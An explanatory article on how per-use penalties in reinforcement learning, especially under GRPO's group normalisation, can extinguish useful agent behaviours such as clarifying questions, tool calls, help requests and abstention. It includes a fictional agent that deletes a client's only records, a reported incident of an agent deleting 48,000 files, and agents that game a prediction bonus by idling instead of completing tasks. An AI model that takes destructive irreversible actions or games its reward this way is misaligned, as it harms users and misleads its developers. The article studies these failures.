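# When penalising a behaviour removes it: tool calls, questions, requests for help and refusals in trained AI agents

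## What does it mean for a penalty to extinguish a behaviour?

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in several steps and can run commands, search the web, edit files or write to its user along the way. Developers train agents by scoring their attempts and adjusting the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. When an agent does something too often, the obvious remedy is to deduct points each time. But the agent may then stop doing it altogether, even in cases where stopping causes damage.

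Suppose a coding assistant can ask its user questions before it acts. Early versions constantly ask which folder or version of Python to use, and whether to go ahead. Users complain, so the developer deducts a little from the assistant's score for every question, and after some more training the complaints stop. Then a user writes "clear out the old test data" in a project where two folders fit the description. One holds files that a script can regenerate in a minute, and the other holds the only copy of a client's records. The earlier assistant would have asked which folder the user meant, but the retrained one picks the second folder and deletes the records.

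The case is fictional, but real coding agents err in both directions. *CONTRA* (2026), a paper on clarification in code generation, describes agents that silently adopt one plausible reading of a request and start building, and agents that ask about things the requirements already settle. As an example of the damage an agent can do, Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *'I broke something'* that a Claude Code agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. That incident isn't evidence about penalties, because failing to ask a question is only one of many ways an agent can come to delete files.

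### Needed and needless uses

A *behaviour class* is a kind of action that one can count across tasks, such as asking the user a question, calling a tool, requesting human help or refusing. A *needed use* of the behaviour is one without which the task would fail or do harm, such as asking which folder the user means when two fit the request. A *needless use* leaves the outcome no better, such as asking the same question when only one folder fits.

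Many real questions fall between needed and needless because they raise the odds of success slightly, so an experimenter has to choose a cutoff. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, take the tool away and count it as needed if the model then fails the task. Whether a tool is needed by this test depends on the model as much as on the task, and it changes during training. Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SAAS*, trained a model to answer questions using a search engine. The share of questions it could answer without searching rose from 12.7% at training step 100 to 24.3% at step 300, so some searches that were needed early on later became needless.

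A *flat penalty* subtracts the same amount from the agent's score each time it uses the behaviour, whether or not the behaviour was needed. If the agent asks *N* questions and the penalty for each is *c*, its score is the task reward minus *cN*. A *conditional penalty* applies only in some circumstances, for example only when the agent solved the task.

Suppose the assistant faces 100 tasks and needs to ask a question in 10 of them. *Needed-use recall* is the share of those 10 in which it asks. The numbers below are invented to illustrate what a penalty can do.

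| | Asks, on the 10 tasks that need it | Asks, on the other 90 | Total | Needed-use recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the penalty | 9 | 31 | 40 | 90% |
| Only needless questions fall | 9 | 6 | 15 | 90% |
| Both kinds fall | 4 | 11 | 15 | 40% |
| Questions stop | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

*Extinction*, shown in the bottom row, means that the behaviour falls to a rate near zero even where the agent needs it. The developer wanted to reduce only the needless questions, but the total doesn't show whether this happened, because it is also 15 when both kinds fall. Even if the assistant stops asking questions entirely, its average success rate may barely change, because only a tenth of the tasks needed a question and it will guess some of those right. Detecting the loss requires separate measurement on the tasks that need the behaviour, which is why *CONTRA* reports clarification recall for coding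 agents.

It takes very little pressure to reduce tool calls on hard tasks as well as easy ones. Sun and colleagues did no training and only told models that tools were expensive and should be used sparingly, yet calls fell on both.

### Why developers penalise at all

An extra tool call adds its own fee and delay, and it also makes later steps more expensive, because the model must read what the agent produced at earlier steps, as the survey *Toward Efficient Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains. The survey finds the field converging on design principles that include rewards for minimising tool calls, so penalties of this sort are ordinary practice. Questions also use up a user's patience. On software tasks, *Asking What Matters* (2026) reports that excess questions waste the user's effort without improving the result, because the irrelevant material they bring in offsets any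 useful information they add.

The excess is easiest to measure for search. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) took queries that six models had handled correctly and removed searches from each run one at a time to find the smallest number that still gave a correct result. The models averaged 0.620 searches per query when 0.364 would have been enough, an excess of 70.5%, ranging from 43.0% for Mistral-Small-24B to 84.9% for Llama-3.3-70B. The excess is only about a quarter of a search per query, and the method leaves out every query that the models got wrong.

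The results look worse in another of their tests, which raised the cap on searches by OpenAI's o4-mini from 3 to 19. The number of tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) used per correct response rose from about 4,660 to 9,120, while overall accuracy fell from 60.85% to 60.05%.

Extra calls can add errors, too. Across nine models, Xie and colleagues found that search raised accuracy on answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%. On questions with no available answer, it lowered the rate at which models correctly declined to answer (*abstention*) from 54.7% to 47.7%. In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) found a similar loss of accuracy in grade-school mathematics. They sorted the problems by whether a model could mostly solve them unaided. On the ones it could, models given tools still made 0.93 calls per problem on average, and mean accuracy fell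 in all three groups of models, by between 3.29 and 14.48 percentage points. Some of that drop may be an artefact, because selecting problems that models solved without tools inflates the tool-free score. On the problems that models mostly failed unaided, tools raised the frontier models' accuracy from 16.42% to 45.97%. The sorting probably exaggerates this gain a little as well, but the gain is far too large for sorting alone to explain, and a poorly designed penalty on tool calls risks losing it.

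Training causes some of the overuse of search. Tang and colleagues rewarded an agent only for correct answers. By step 50 nearly every attempt included a search, and the share of searches made after the agent already had enough evidence rose towards 50%. Training favoured searching because it often helps, and the reward did not penalise unnecessary searches. The natural fix is to penalise each search.

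### How training acts on a penalty

An agent's *policy* assigns a probability to each action it could take next, such as asking, deleting or searching. For a language-model agent, the policy is the model itself, and the probabilities depend on the conversation so far. A *rollout* is one complete attempt at a task, sampled from the model during training, and the *reward* is the number that scores it. Reinforcement learning samples rollouts, scores them, and changes the model so that higher-scoring ones become more likely.

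A rollout's *advantage* is how much better or worse it does than some baseline. Training makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). A rollout with zero advantage produces no push either way.

Much of the research on tool use computes the advantage with *Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. GRPO samples a group of *G* rollouts for the same task and scores each against the others:

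$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of rollout *i*. Subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation is called *group normalisation*. In the basic version, every token in a rollout receives the same advantage, so training raises or lowers the probability of the whole rollout, including the question.

Suppose the assistant makes four attempts at the two-folder task, with a reward of 1 for deleting the right files and a penalty of 0.1 for asking a question. Two attempts ask and then succeed, earning 0.9 each. One guesses correctly and earns 1, and one guesses wrong and earns 0. The mean is 0.7 and the standard deviation is about 0.41, so the advantages are roughly +0.49 for each attempt that asked, +0.74 for the correct guess and −1.72 for the wrong one. Asking becomes more likely on this task despite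 the penalty, although the correct guess is reinforced more. In a project with only one candidate folder, all four attempts succeed, so their rewards differ only by the penalty and asking becomes less likely. The developer intended this, but both tasks update the same model. Whether asking survives overall depends in part on how often guesses are wrong and how much a wrong guess reduces the reward.

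The advantages feed into the quantity that training maximises, which Lambert writes compactly as:

$$J(\theta) = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big(\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\Big)$$

The ratio $\rho_i$ is the probability of rollout *i* under the updated model $\pi_\theta$ divided by its probability under the model that produced it. Clipping removes the incentive to push this ratio further once it has moved more than $\varepsilon$ from 1, which keeps each update small.

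The last part is the *KL term*, which measures how far the model's probabilities have drifted from those of a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, usually the model at the start of training, and subtracts a penalty for that drift. A larger $\beta$ holds the model closer to the reference; *DeepSeekMath* used 0.04, with 64 rollouts per question. If the reference model asked questions, the KL term works against removing that behaviour. Some recipes omit the term, so their objectives contain no explicit pull back towards the old behaviour. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) does this when training models to use tools in mathematics, and *Empowering RepoQA-Agent based on Reinforcement Learning Driven by Monte-carlo Tree Search* (2025) does it to allow more exploration.

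Two other methods usually come before reinforcement learning of this kind or run alongside it. In *supervised fine-tuning*, the model learns to imitate example responses the developer has chosen. In *preference tuning*, people or other models compare responses to the same request, and training makes the preferred response more likely, either directly from the pairs or through a separate reward model that predicts the preferences.

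### Explicit and implicit penalties

The penalty of 0.1 per question is explicit, because developers wrote it into the reward and can reduce it. A penalty is implicit when a rater or grader scores the behaviour low without a rule that says to. Raters who compare two responses side by side may prefer the one that attempts the task to the one that asks a question. An automatic grader that runs tests on finished code gives no reward to a rollout that ended with a question, however sensible the question was. Supervised fine-tuning can have a similar effect without any score if every example in the data opens with a complete request and goes straight to the answer, because the model then imitates agents that never had a reason to ask.

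In GRPO, rewarding the absence of a behaviour has the same effect as penalising the behaviour. A bonus of 0.1 for every rollout without a question gives exactly the same advantages as a penalty of 0.1 for every rollout with one, because subtracting the group mean cancels any constant. A developer who has never penalised questions may therefore still be training against them. This is harder to notice than an explicit penalty because the preference is spread across thousands of separate judgements rather than written in a line of code.

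### Two words with other meanings

Many text-generation services offer a setting called "frequency penalty". It lowers the odds of a token according to how often that token has already appeared in the output, which reduces repetition. It applies during text generation, does not change the model, and does not affect how often an agent asks questions or calls tools across tasks.

"Extinction" is borrowed loosely from psychology, where it means both a procedure and its effect: the experimenter stops rewarding a learned behaviour, and the behaviour fades. A rat that no longer gets food for pressing a lever eventually stops pressing. Adding an unpleasant consequence is punishment, and deducting reward for each question an agent asks is closer to that. Giving no credit for questions is closer to extinction in the psychologist's sense. For AI agents, "extinction" means that the behaviour's rate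 falls to near zero, even in situations where the agent needs the behaviour, whichever of the two procedures caused the fall.

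## When does the reward itself make "never" the best policy?

In the two-folder example, which covered one task and four attempts, asking became more likely despite its penalty. Even if training always produced the policy with the highest expected reward, the agent might still never ask a question, and the fault would then lie in the reward rather than the training algorithm.

### The rule

Let *x* stand for everything the agent can see before it acts, such as the request, the files and the conversation so far. *P*(needed | *x*) is the probability, given *x*, that the task needs the behaviour. *V* is the amount by which the behaviour raises the expected task reward when the task does need it, and *c* is the penalty per use, needed or not. Using the behaviour therefore changes the expected reward by

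$$P(\text{needed}\mid x)\,(V-c)\;+\;\big(1-P(\text{needed}\mid x)\big)(-c)\;=\;P(\text{needed}\mid x)\,V-c$$

A reward-maximising agent uses the behaviour when *P*(needed | *x*) × *V* is greater than *c*. "Never" is the best policy when this condition fails for every *x* the agent meets in training, even the one where the behaviour is most likely to be needed.

The rule is a simple case of what decision theorists call the value of information, which Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, trace to work by Raiffa and Schlaifer in 1961 and Howard in 1966. In the general version, the agent assigns a probability *b*(θ) to each thing θ that the user might want, and taking action *a* would earn *U*(θ, *a*). Acting at once is worth

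$$W(b)=\max_a \sum_\theta b(\theta)\,U(\theta,a)$$

The agent values a question by working out what *W* would become after each possible reply, averaging over the replies, and subtracting the present *W*. It asks the most valuable question if that value exceeds *c*. With two equally likely folders, a guess is worth 0.5 and acting after a reply is worth 1, so the question is worth 0.5. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) presents an assistant built on the same comparison.

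### Three agents under one penalty

Suppose 5% of tasks are ambiguous, and asking raises the success rate on those from 0.5 to 1.0. The agent always succeeds on the other 95%, whether or not it asks. *V* is 0.5, and the penalty at which never asking becomes the best policy depends on how well the agent can spot the ambiguous tasks.

An agent that recognises every ambiguous task has *P*(needed | *x*) = 1 when it meets one, so it asks as long as *c* is below 0.5. An agent that cannot tell the tasks apart has *P* = 0.05 every time, and it stops asking once *c* exceeds 0.025. Between these lies an agent with a warning sign, perhaps two similar folder names, that appears on 80% of ambiguous tasks and 10% of clear ones. When the sign appears, Bayes' rule gives

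$$P(\text{needed}\mid\text{sign})=\frac{0.05\times0.8}{0.05\times0.8+0.95\times0.1}=\frac{0.04}{0.135}\approx0.30$$

This agent stops asking when *c* exceeds about 0.148.

| What the agent can detect | Highest *P*(needed) | Stops asking when *c* exceeds | With *c* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every ambiguous task | 1.00 | 0.500 | Asks on every ambiguous task |
| A warning sign | 0.30 | 0.148 | Never asks |
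| Nothing | 0.05 | 0.025 | Never asks |

In the middle row, an agent that never asks succeeds on 97.5% of tasks, so its average reward is 0.975. An agent that asks whenever the warning sign appears succeeds on 99.5%, but it loses 0.2 on the 13.5% of tasks where it asks, which brings its average down to 0.968. Never asking therefore earns 0.007 more. The same penalty would be harmless for a model that recognises ambiguity well, so a value of *c* that a developer found safe on one model may eliminate questions in another.

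Never asking is the right policy for the agent with the warning sign if each question really does make the user 0.2 worse off. Dong and colleagues tested a case like this with Gemini 2.5 Flash, in a game where the agent identifies an animal or a disease by asking yes-or-no questions. With a penalty of 0.05 per question, their value-of-information method scored 5.01, against 3.65 for the best of the other strategies they had tuned. With a penalty of 0.20, the best of the other strategies was to ask nothing and score 0, although an agent that asks nothing almost never names the right answer. Their own method kept asking and scored −0.96. A perfect optimiser would have stopped, so the model probably overestimated the value of its questions.

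### Gains that the reward leaves out

The trouble starts when the reward understates what the behaviour is worth to the user.

Sometimes the benefit arrives after the scored turn, as when a grader or rater judges only a single reply, and that reply is a question. If the question earns 0 where a guess would have earned 0.5 on average, *V* is −0.5 and the agent stops asking even without a penalty. Benchmarks often have the same problem. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, surveyed popular evaluations and found that the vast majority grade answers as either right or wrong, which gives no credit for requesting clarification. They argue that developers in effect optimise these scores when they choose data, architectures and algorithms. If so, the pressure against asking comes from those choices as well as from the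 reward function.

Training may also include too few tasks that need the behaviour. Dong and colleagues note that well-known agent benchmarks assume the user's first instruction is complete and unambiguous. If only 1% of training tasks were ambiguous, the agent with the warning sign would stop asking at a *c* of about 0.037 instead of 0.148. If 20% of its users' requests then turned out to be ambiguous, the same sign would mean a 67% chance of ambiguity and a question would be worth up to 0.33, but the agent would already have learned to ignore the sign. The agent that recognises every ambiguous task avoids this problem as long as training includes some of them. If training includes none, the reward has no bearing on what the agent does when it meets one.

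The behaviour can also prevent far more harm in deployment than in training. A training reward typically gives 0 for deleting the wrong folder, whatever the folder held. Suppose losing the client's records is worth −20 to the user. A guess then has an expected value of −9.5, asking is worth 1, and *V* rises from 0.5 to 10.5. At *c* = 0.2, even the agent that cannot tell the tasks apart should now ask every time, because 5% of 10.5 is 0.525, which is more than *c*.

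Standard evaluations miss this gap because they count every error the same. *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives each of 15,000 questions its own penalty for errors, using language models to judge which mistakes would matter most. On a sample of 1,500 questions, the models' ranking had a correlation of 0.71 with that of 25 human annotators. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 75.0% of the answerable questions correctly, compared with 60.8% for the older GPT-5. But GPT-5.6 Sol scored slightly lower on overall utility (0.730 against 0.735) because it declined only 62.4% of the questions that called for a refusal, while GPT-5 declined 79.6%.

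### Setting a price on help

Min, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Regulation and Requesting Interventions*, included a penalty for requesting help in the reward and searched for the penalty that produced as much help as their budget allowed. Their agent, a small Llama model, used text descriptions of a simulated house to find objects for people who gave vague hints and sometimes moved things. At each step a second model, the helper, decided whether the agent should carry on or a stronger model should take over for that step. Each request for help subtracted *r* from the reward. Success at the end earned 1 and failure earned 0.

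Help at one step changes the situations that the agent meets later, and so how much more help it will want. Leaving aside a discount for later steps, Min and colleagues write the value of a situation *s* as

$$V_s(r)=S_s-r\,M_s(r)$$

where *S* is the chance of eventual success and *M* is the expected number of requests from that point on. The helper should request help when the extra chance of success exceeds *r* times the extra requests. This is the same rule as before, except that the cost now includes any further requests that the first one leads to.

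Min and colleagues tried a helper that ignored those later effects and requested help whenever the agent's predicted chance of success fell below a threshold. It solved 42.5% of the harder tasks with 1.0 requests per task, while requesting help at random solved 47.5% with 1.1. The stronger model would get the agent unstuck and hand back control, but the agent would soon get stuck again. The gap is only two of 40 test tasks, but the result does at least show that predicting failure well isn't enough to decide well when to request help.

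Training a new helper for every candidate price would have been expensive. Instead, Min and colleagues triggered help at random on 1,000 training tasks, at rates from never to every step, and recorded which situations followed which. From this table and a model that predicts success, they could compute the best policy for any *r* in minutes, along with the number of requests it would make. They adjusted *r* until that number fit their budget, *C*, and then trained the helper to imitate the resulting decisions. On the harder tasks this gave:

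| Price of help | Tasks solved | Requests per task |
|---|---|---|
| No help available | 30.0% | 0 |
| High *r* | 47.5% | 0.4 |
| Middle *r* | 62.5% | 1.0 |
| Low *r* | 60.0% | 2.2 |
| Help at every step | 67.5% | 7.8 |

At the middle penalty, the helper made about an eighth as many requests as a policy of constant help and solved only two fewer of the 40 tasks. At the high penalty it solved six fewer than at the middle one, so the additional requests it dropped were probably ones the agent needed. The low and middle penalties differed by only one task, which means little. The forecast number of requests was accurate at the high penalty (0.4 expected and 0.4 made) but only half the actual number at the low one (1.1 expected and 2.2 made), which matters to anyone who has to stay within a limit on requests.

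None of these penalties eliminated the behaviour, because Min and colleagues chose them to fit a budget for help. They warn that too little incentive leads an agent to avoid help altogether, as the rule predicts once *r* exceeds the highest ratio of extra success to extra requests in any situation. The help here came from another model, and requests for a person's time would presumably call for a higher penalty.

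### Do models act on their own uncertainty?

The rule assumes that an agent acts on its own estimate of whether it needs the behaviour. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, tested a version of this assumption on ten models, with no further training. The prompt offered 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −λ for a wrong answer, and it asked the model to state its confidence. An answer that is correct with probability *p* earns *p* − (1 − *p*)λ on average, so a model should answer only if

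$$p\ \ge\ \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

With λ = 1 the model needs to be 50% sure, with λ = 10 about 91%, and with λ = 100 about 99%.

The models' abstention rates barely changed as λ rose from 0.1 to 100. Telling them to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference either. Wang and colleagues then decided for the models by applying the formula to their stated confidence. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, with penalties of 10 and above, this raised GPT-5-mini's normalised score from −0.537 to −0.087 and GPT-5-nano's from −0.688 to −0.004. All ten models improved, so their stated confidence contained useful information that they hadn't used in their decisions. But none of them scored above 0, the score for abstaining every time, and some of the gain must come from answering less. Their stated confidence was also often very far from their accuracy,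 by an average of 84 percentage points for GPT-4.1-mini.

Larger models do somewhat better. Kalai and colleagues told Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 the scoring rule for a set of factual questions, and all four abstained more as the penalty for errors rose, but not enough. When the penalty for an error was 3 or 9 points, each scored worse than a model that never answered.

A model that abstains more may be responding to the prompt's wording rather than to the penalty for a wrong answer. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised abstention from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the required confidence from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points, when it should have raised it. Even when Moon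 gave the models the probability that their answer was correct, so that they only had to compare two numbers, the threshold hardly affected their choices. Asking models to think about consequences is also unreliable. When Lei and colleagues told four models to assess the risk of each question before answering, utility rose by 0.144 for DeepSeek V4 Flash but by only 0.004 for Qwen3.7 Plus.

Uncertainty can still affect what models do. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Gemma 3 27B abstained more often when its confidence was low. It was as likely to abstain as to answer at a confidence of 38.6%, although no one had stated a threshold. But many models seem unable to adjust their threshold when a prompt changes the stakes.

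Training could still change this behaviour, because a penalty in the reward changes the model directly and doesn't depend on the model reading about the penalty and applying it. So these experiments don't show that the rule fails for trained agents. They do suggest that a model can have the information that would identify an ambiguous task and still behave like the agent that cannot tell which tasks are ambiguous.

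### Lowering the cost and improving recognition

A developer whose agent has stopped asking can lower *c* or help the agent recognise when it needs to ask. If the agent cannot tell the tasks apart, no value of *c* gives a good result. The agent never asks when *c* is above 0.025 and asks on every task when *c* is below 0.025. At the lower values, 95% of its questions are needless, and the users' original complaint returns.

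For the agent with the warning sign, lowering *c* from 0.2 to 0.14 brings questions back on 80% of the ambiguous tasks, but about 70% of the questions are needless. A developer could instead leave *c* at 0.2 and reduce false alarms from 10% of clear tasks to 5%. When the sign appeared, the task would then have a 46% chance of being ambiguous, which is enough to justify a question at any *c* up to about 0.23. The agent would ask on the same 80% of ambiguous tasks, with half as many needless questions.

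Better recognition may not be enough to keep the agent asking. If the sign appeared on all ambiguous tasks but still on 10% of clear ones, the agent would stop asking once *c* reached about 0.17, so a penalty of 0.2 would still eliminate its questions. If the grader stops at the first reply, *V* is negative, and the agent won't ask however small the penalty is or however well it recognises the need.

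## Why can a behaviour vanish even when using it would still pay?

Suppose the grader scores only the finished work, training includes some tasks that need a question, and the request and files contain enough information to identify those tasks. By the rule above, the best policy is to ask on those tasks. The assistant may still stop asking, because training can reach that policy only through many small changes to a single model. Each change depends on the attempts the model happens to make, and the behaviour can disappear before training reaches the best policy.

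### Rare cases share parameters with common ones

A very simple model can show the first way this happens. It asks a question with probability

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(b+wx)}}$$

where *x* = 1 if the task needs a question and *x* = 0 if it doesn't. The sum *b* + *wx* is the *logit* of asking. A logit of 0 means that the model asks half the time, and a lower one means that it asks less often. The parameter *b* affects every task, while *w* affects only those that need a question.

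Let 1% of tasks need a question. Asking raises the task reward by *V* = 1 on those and by nothing on the rest, and each question costs *c* = 0.1. At the start the model cannot tell the tasks apart and asks 30% of the time on both kinds, so *p*(1 − *p*) = 0.21. The expected reward changes with each parameter as follows:

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial w}=0.01\times(1-0.1)\times0.21\approx0.0019$$

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial b}=0.0019-0.99\times0.1\times0.21\approx-0.0189$$

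Training changes each parameter in proportion to its derivative. With a step size of 1, the logit on tasks that need a question changes by −0.0189 + 0.0019 = −0.017, so the model becomes less likely to ask on these tasks, even though asking there raises the reward by 0.9 after the penalty is subtracted. If the two kinds of task had separate parameters, the same step would have raised that logit by 0.0019. The penalty for a needless question is small, but there are 99 clear tasks for every one that needs a question, and all of them push *b* down.

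The fall does reverse eventually. As needless questions become rare, they exert less pressure on *b*, while *w* keeps growing. How low the rate goes first depends on how common the needed cases are. Following the exact gradients in small steps gives:

| Tasks that need a question | Lowest rate of asking on those tasks | Chance that eight attempts at one include a question |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | about 7% | 45% |
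| 1% | about 0.14% | 1.1% |
| 0.2% | effectively zero | effectively zero |

In the middle row, the rate of asking drops below 1% after about 2,000 steps of size 1 and takes tens of thousands more steps to recover. If more than about 5% of tasks needed a question, the rate of asking on those tasks would rise from the first step.

A real language model has billions of parameters and can separate the two kinds of task much better than *b* and *w* can, so the toy model probably exaggerates the problem. The toy model also starts with no ability to tell the tasks apart, which is the worst case. If it had started by asking on 30% of the tasks that need a question and 3% of the others, the first step would have raised the logit for the tasks that need one by about 0.0009. An agent that already asks selectively is therefore safer to penalise than one that asks indiscriminately, even if both ask equally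 often when a question is needed.

### When no attempt includes a question

The recovery in the toy model relies on exact gradients, which average over every attempt the model could make, whereas real training uses only a sample of attempts. At the low point of the middle row, when the model makes a group of eight attempts at a task where it needs to ask, there is only about a 1.1% chance that any of them includes a question. Such tasks are 1% of the total, so only about one group in 9,000 contains any evidence that asking helps.

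In the other groups on these tasks, the model guesses and fails in all eight attempts, so every attempt earns 0. *Don't Tell the Answer, Truly Guide the Reasoning During RL Rollouts* (2025) points out that identical rewards make every advantage zero, so such a group has no effect on the model, even though the model needed to ask to succeed.

Reinforcement learning researchers have met this problem in much smaller systems. In a standard test called Continuous Mountain Car, an underpowered car starts in a valley and must rock back and forth to reach a flag at the top of a hill. *GEP-PG* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) describes the reward as 100 for reaching the flag, minus 0.1*a*² at each step for an acceleration of *a*. The car can reach the flag only by using large accelerations. But until it gets there for the first time, every acceleration only lowers its score, so its best option is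 to stay still.

Colas and colleagues trained the car with DDPG, an algorithm that improves a policy by following gradients and adds random noise so that the policy tries new things. They ran each version 1,000 times. The car reached the flag within 50,000 steps in 42% of trials when noise was added to the policy's parameters, and in 22% when it was added to the car's actions. A method that ignored the reward and looked for varied outcomes reached the flag after about 3,900 steps on average. So the flag isn't hard to find, and they blame the misleading reward for DDPG's failures. However, their comparison changes the whole method of exploration, so we can't tell from it how often DDPG would have succeeded without the penalty on acceleration.

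A second line of research studies agents that must give up reward to find out how well they are doing. In *Active Reinforcement Learning* by Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020), an agent earns a reward for each action but sees it only if it accepts an immediate deduction from its return. Because one more observation rarely changes which action looks best, an agent that considers only the next observation values it at close to nothing and stops observing too early, even where several observations together would have changed its choice. Krueger and colleagues propose estimating how many observations it would take to change the agent's choice, and comparing the total deduction for them with the expected loss from settling on an action now.

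Stopping can also be correct in the setting of *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2018), where an agent sees its reward only if it accepts a penalty for asking. The agent should never ask if the penalty is large relative to what it can earn. Even with a small penalty, the best strategy is to ask for a while and then stop for good, since the agent keeps what it has learned. Asking which folder a user means is different because the question is new in each project.

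Optimism, a common remedy for too little exploration, can fail here too. It means treating anything untested as valuable until experience shows otherwise. *Beyond Optimism* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) describes a corridor with a small coin nearby and a large one at the far end. The agent observes a coin's value only if it first presses a button, which carries a penalty. An optimistic agent treats both coins as equally valuable, so it takes the nearer one without pressing the button. It then observes no reward that could correct its estimate, so it repeats the same choice forever.

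The example belongs to a framework introduced in *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) for agents that don't always see their rewards, such as a household robot whose owner has gone out. *Beyond Optimism*, by Parisi and colleagues, solves the corridor problem by sending the agent from time to time to whichever combination of situation and action it has tried least, regardless of its estimated value. The paper proves that this leads to the best policy, because the agent never stops trying any action completely. But the proof and the tests concern small worlds where a program can count every combination. A language model has far too many possible situations and replies for that, so a developer would have to decide in advance which behaviours to keep sampling.

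### Why a smaller penalty may not help

If questions are disappearing, the obvious response is to reduce the penalty. Under GRPO this may change nothing. Take eight attempts at a clear task, all successful, of which four included a question. With a penalty of 0.01, the rewards are 0.99 and 1, the mean is 0.995 and the standard deviation is 0.005. Each attempt that asked gets an advantage of

$$\frac{0.99-0.995}{0.005}=-1$$

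and each of the others gets +1. With a penalty of 0.5, the rewards are 0.5 and 1, the mean is 0.75, the standard deviation is 0.25, and the advantages are again −1 and +1. Dividing by the standard deviation has cancelled the size of the penalty.

The size of the penalty doesn't cancel when rewards also vary for other reasons. Suppose half of the attempts fail for reasons unrelated to asking, and half of the successes and half of the failures included a question. The standard deviation of the rewards is then about 0.5, nearly all of it due to the difference between success and failure.

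| Gap in advantage between not asking and asking | Penalty 0.01 | Penalty 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| All eight attempts succeed | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Half fail for unrelated reasons | 0.02 | 0.89 |

A penalty of 0.01 is thus a hundred times stronger in the first group than in the second. It may look harmless early in training, when outcomes vary so much that it has little effect. As the agent improves, every attempt succeeds in more of the groups, so the same penalty discourages asking more strongly.

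Normalisation also removes information about how much a needed question increases the reward. On a task where asking always succeeds and guessing always fails, a penalty of 0.1 gives attempts that ask a reward of 0.9 and the rest 0. If half of the attempts ask, normalisation turns these rewards into advantages of +1 and −1. The 0.9 gained from a needed question therefore produces advantages of the same size as the 0.1 lost on a needless one. With very large groups, the toy model's logit for asking on tasks that need a question would fall at first whenever fewer than a third of tasks needed one, whatever the penalty. Without normalisation, the threshold was about 5%.

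Several papers describe parts of this effect. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that dividing by the standard deviation gives more weight to groups whose rewards barely differ. Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, leaves out the division, but its updates are noisier. *GDPO* (2026) gives an example with two attempts and two yes-or-no rewards, where the better attempt gets the same advantage whether it scores one point higher or two. According to *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), when 15 of 16 attempts are correct, a length penalty can give a correct answer of above-average length a negative advantage.

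The best experimental evidence comes from a study of a small bonus rather than a penalty. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, trained agents in ALFWorld, a text-based game of household tasks with up to 50 moves. At each move, the agent also predicted what it would observe next, and it earned a bonus when its predictions improved. The bonus could total at most 0.1 per game, compared with a reward of 10 for completing the task.

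With ordinary GRPO, an agent based on the four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and given a bonus for predicting its observations ended up completing at most 1% of its tasks, compared with 49.5% for one trained without the bonus. Wang got the same result after cutting the bonus to a third and then to a tenth. The agents had learned to stay where nothing surprising happened, predicting their observations perfectly but using all 50 moves without completing the tasks. Early in training, many groups consisted entirely of failures, so the bonus was often the main source of reward differences within a group, and normalisation scaled those differences up even when the bonus was small.

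Removing only the division by the standard deviation restored success to 51.6%, almost the same as the 52.6% for an agent with neither the bonus nor the division. Keeping the division but dropping groups in which every attempt failed gave 39.6%. Most of these variants had only one run, but on ALFWorld all eleven runs that kept both the bonus and the ordinary normalisation collapsed or, in Wang's words, ended in an "absorbing state".

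Amplification doesn't always eliminate useful behaviour. When Wang replaced the bonus with random numbers that varied by the same amount, success fell to 23.4% but didn't get stuck at zero. The baseline runs also penalised invalid actions by 0.1, under the same normalisation, and none collapsed. An agent loses nothing by giving up invalid actions, because they are never useful. A penalty on questions is more dangerous because some questions are needed and the agent can always avoid the penalty by not asking.

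Wang also tried to rescue agents after they had collapsed. Switching off the division left success at zero in all 11 later checks. Gradually withdrawing the bonus also failed if the bonus was still substantial when performance began to fall. Withdrawing it early in training saved the agent, which finished at 40.1%. We would expect this pattern if the collapsed agents no longer produced the successful attempts they needed to learn from. Similarly, if a developer removes a penalty after an agent has stopped asking questions, the questions may not return.

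### Settling on one way to succeed

Training can also drop a behaviour because another way of succeeding scores slightly better. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, trace this to a quantity that methods such as GRPO implicitly minimise, the *reverse KL divergence*:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,p^*)=\sum_o \pi(o)\,\log\frac{\pi(o)}{p^*(o)}$$

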